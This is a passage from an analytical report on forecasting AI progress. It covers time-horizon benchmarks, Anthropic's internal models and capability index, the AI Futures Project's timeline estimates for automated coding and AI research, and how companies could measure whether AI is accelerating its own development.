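| 24 | 4,000 hours | 400 hours | 40 hours |

If both horizons double at the same rate, the messy horizon stays a year behind the clean one, which stays ten times as long. If the messy horizon doubles half as fast, it is two years behind by the time it reaches 40 hours, and the clean horizon is then 100 times as long. After that, the lag grows by a year every two years.

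A fixed lag would make clean benchmarks very useful, because this year's results would roughly show what agents could do with messy work next year. Even a large gap in horizons could mean a fairly short lag. Redwood Research estimated that horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite, which is a lag of about 16 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. But if agents improve half as fast at messy work, forecasts based on clean tasks will be further off every year.

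A company could probably find out within six months whether its agents' messy horizon doubles every 3.6 months or every 7.2 months. Suppose it keeps a fixed set of 200 messy tasks that each take a person eight hours. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula predicts that the agent will initially complete 35% of them. Six months later, its successor would complete 60% at the faster doubling rate and 48% at the slower one. The margin of error with 200 tasks is about seven points, so the company could probably tell the difference. After three months, the predictions would be 48% and 41%, which are too close to tell apart.

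The existing evidence is mixed. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's success rate on its hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Assuming the same slope, that is equivalent to a horizon doubling every 1.6 months, so messy coding would be catching up with clean coding. But some of the rise could have come from staff writing clearer requests, and even a vague coding request ends in a program that somebody can run.

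Results look worse on tasks that depend on research judgment. In TASTE, the test of choosing between research proposals, newer models scored about as well as a coin toss. A single "messy" horizon could therefore rise quickly because of the coding tasks in it, even if agents got no better at choosing experiments. Companies should report results for coding and research judgment separately.

Reliability may lag too. In early 2026, commenters on the blog post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the horizons at 50% and 80% success seemed to be diverging after long growing together. Claude Opus 4.6 stood out from earlier models at 50% but was roughly on their trend line at 80%. Some METR staff suspected noise in the 50% figures. The 80% figure matters more for messy work, where mistakes are harder to spot and fix, so it would help if companies published both figures for the same tasks.

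### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

A capability index can be used to express a company's lead over the public in months. If the best internal model scores five points above the best public one, and scores are rising by 29 points a year, the public is about two months behind. At 15 points a year, roughly Anthropic's earlier pace, the same gap would be four months.

Unreleased models' lead over public ones seems to vary a lot. In METR's chart of Anthropic's scores, dprkay noticed that two unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and their scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. That is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay thinks these unreleased models are different versions of the same pretrained models as the public ones. An unreleased model from a new and larger class could be much further ahead.

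Unreleased models also affect estimates of the trend. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration was about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and that adding the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. The internal models are more useful for showing the shape of the trend.

An invented example shows why. Suppose one person thinks Anthropic's pace rose permanently to 29 points a year in October 2025. Another thinks it stayed at 15, apart from a single jump of seven points when Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026. They would expect these gains since October 2025:

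| Date | Lasting change of pace | Single jump | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 14.5 points | 14.5 points | 0 |
| July 2026 | 21.8 points | 18.3 points | 3.5 points |
| October 2026 | 29 points | 22 points | 7 points |

If the newest public models date from July, the two accounts differ by 3.5 points, which normal scatter between models can easily hide. With internal models from October, the difference doubles to 7 points. Those models are also at the end of the chart, where a few high scores tilt a fitted line more than in the middle.

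The internal models in METR's data fit a lasting change in pace better than a single jump, though a smaller jump combined with a faster pace is still possible.

Data from the next year should settle which pace is right, because by October 2027 the old pace would add about 15 points and the new one about 29. The company would need to publish a score for every model that most of its staff could use, along with the date they got access. If it added only its best internal models to the end of the chart, the line would look too steep.

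### From measurements to forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. It also maintains a mathematical model that uses measurements like the ones in this report to predict when AI will reach certain milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

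The model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for better training methods. One of its inputs is the effective compute an Automated Coder would require. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated this in three ways and combined the results.

The time horizon method involves choosing the horizon an Automated Coder would need and estimating when agents will reach it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) explains that Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. Nobody knows the right requirement, and the forecasters say it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

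It is also hard to guess how much a given horizon would speed up research. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* suggested that horizons of around six months, or about 1,000 working hours, would probably be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies. At the pace of the time, agents would have reached that length in early 2028, though the post predicted a slowdown. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast in October 2026. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives a horizon of only about 55 hours by that month.

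**Coding uplift.** This is the method the forecasters trust most. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest grows exponentially. The number of months until an Automated Coder is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The bracket is 19, which is about 4.2 doublings, so the Automated Coder arrives 21 months later, in May 2028. The date depends heavily on the inputs:

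| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |

The 1.04 figure comes from METR's second developer trial, and Kokotajlo treats it as something like a lower bound. The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's poll about Mythos Preview.

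The doubling time is harder to estimate. Anthropic's surveys suggest that coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

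Subtracting 1 makes the calculation very sensitive to errors in the first survey. If the true uplift had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the uncorrected doubling time would have been 2.7 months, and if it had been 1.1, 1.4 months. The first survey also covered only people chosen for being among the heaviest users of Claude Code, so the two surveys' respondents aren't really comparable. A company could provide much better inputs by asking the same random sample of staff the same questions every quarter.

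The forecasters found that the leading AI company's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extended this relationship to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

If the relationship had held at 29 points a year, Anthropic's revenue would have grown about 86-fold in a year. The forecasters estimate that it actually grew about tenfold a year for several years. Either revenue takes time to catch up with ability, or the recent points are worth less to customers than the earlier ones. Anthropic's index also isn't identical to Epoch AI's.

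Industry totals can be misleading too. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

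The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is modest evidence, since the same person had guessed the inputs for all three. The forecasters' overall medians for the Automated Coder were still far apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

### What changed in November 2026

Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its forecasters expected a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also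 gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason. The forecasters took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given this a probability of less than 4%.

The surprise concerned the speedup from AI, an assumption that had already affected forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it assumed less speedup from AI before full automation. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. By November, the estimated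 speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each index point adds | July or December 2027 |
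| Keep only the model's simulated futures with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the full model with many different assumptions and discards the futures that don't match METR's estimate. It gives the earliest date partly because the model includes AI speeding up its own development, which the simple extrapolations mostly leave out. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date was later because the remaining futures had slower growth.

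There are good reasons to be cautious about the February 2027 forecast. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3, and its estimate using all developers' models was 1.4, which would make AI's contribution only about 1.3. The forecasters also acknowledge that they are using a model to look ahead just after it failed to predict the present, and they reached no firm conclusion about why it failed.

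The methods also aren't very independent of each other. They rely mostly on METR's assessment or on surveys and records from Anthropic, so an error in one company's data could affect several rows of the table.

Research judgment is probably the weakest part. In the typical simulated future that passed the filter, AI's judgment already matched the median researcher's in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by Halstead, give this some support. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but on tasks with checkable answers. In TASTE, which has no such answers, Opus 5 did no better than chance. If a company ran the blind comparison of research plans described earlier and found agents' plans clearly worse than the median researcher's, forecasters should discard many of the futures that produce the February date.

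### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Better models help researchers produce the next models sooner, and those models speed up researchers even more. Suppose each stage of progress used to take a year, and the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles after every stage. The first stage then takes six months, the second three months and the third one and a half. The total never exceeds 12 months, however many stages follow. If the pace stays at twice the old one, three stages take 18 months.

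The doubling after every stage is only an illustration, and Cotra also describes forces that work against it, such as good ideas becoming harder to find. The most useful internal figure to track is AI's part of the acceleration, measured the same way every quarter. If it were still around 1.7 in autumn 2027, despite much better models, the extrapolation would look wrong. A rise to 2.5 by the spring would be strong evidence for it.

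Davidson separates two conclusions people have drawn from METR's assessment. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, which Davidson now believes much more strongly. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating without any extra computing power. This depends on three effects all being strong. Better models have to add a lot of research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce better models.

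METR's findings mostly support the first link. They are also evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speedup, but Davidson thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Some improvements may work only in larger training runs, so a company with fixed computing power might never discover them. To test the second link, a company could report how much its training methods improve each quarter and how much computing power it uses for experiments. If the methods improved faster while experiments used no more computing power, the case for a self-sustaining acceleration would be much stronger.

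### Did anyone see it coming?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, even though he had raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had written for Redwood Research that he would radically shorten his forecasts if Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive.

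In Greenblatt's formula, research speed is uplift to the power 0.55. A speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 therefore corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6, while METR's implied speedup of 1.7 requires an uplift of at least 2.6. A trial that took AI away from randomly chosen researchers could distinguish between these, although it would be expensive for the company. An uplift of 1.5 would suggest that Greenblatt was right and that METR's estimate was too high. An uplift of 3 or more would make the lower range very hard to defend.

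Mowshowitz thinks people shouldn't have been surprised. Staff at AI companies had been saying for some time that they saw signs of very fast progress internally, and six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

Forecasters' track records give Mowshowitz some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who read a leader's prediction of six months as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

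That rule is easier to see in hindsight, and outsiders had reason to discount optimistic statements from companies that were raising money. Company staff may also have expected fast progress without expecting AI to cause it. Anthropic gave METR its forecasts for a future model. If the company published such forecasts alongside the actual results after each model came out, readers could see whether staff had predicted the acceleration or were also surprised by it.

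### What would change the sceptics' minds?

Not everyone accepts that AI is behind the faster progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, and nostalgebraist suspects that this came from the shift to reasoning models and that Anthropic was just late to benefit. Anthropic could test this by publishing how much its models gained each month per unit of computing used for reinforcement learning. A large rise in that figure would favour nostalgebraist's explanation if it came before staff used agents heavily, and METR's if it came afterwards.

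Other sceptics accept the index but doubt that it covers the work that matters. Kapoor and colleagues, who run the CRUX trials, put more weight on long, open-ended tasks in real settings than on benchmarks. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so agents could improve at those twice as fast and still need people to choose the goals, notice dubious results and deal with the other people involved.

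The best figure for this disagreement would be the share of whole research projects that agents finish to an acceptable standard. The company would pick the projects at random from its plans and record how much time people spent helping. If the share rose from 5% to 30% in a year with no extra human help, it would be hard to argue that progress was confined to clean tasks. If it stayed near 5% while the index kept climbing by 29 points a year, forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would look much too early.
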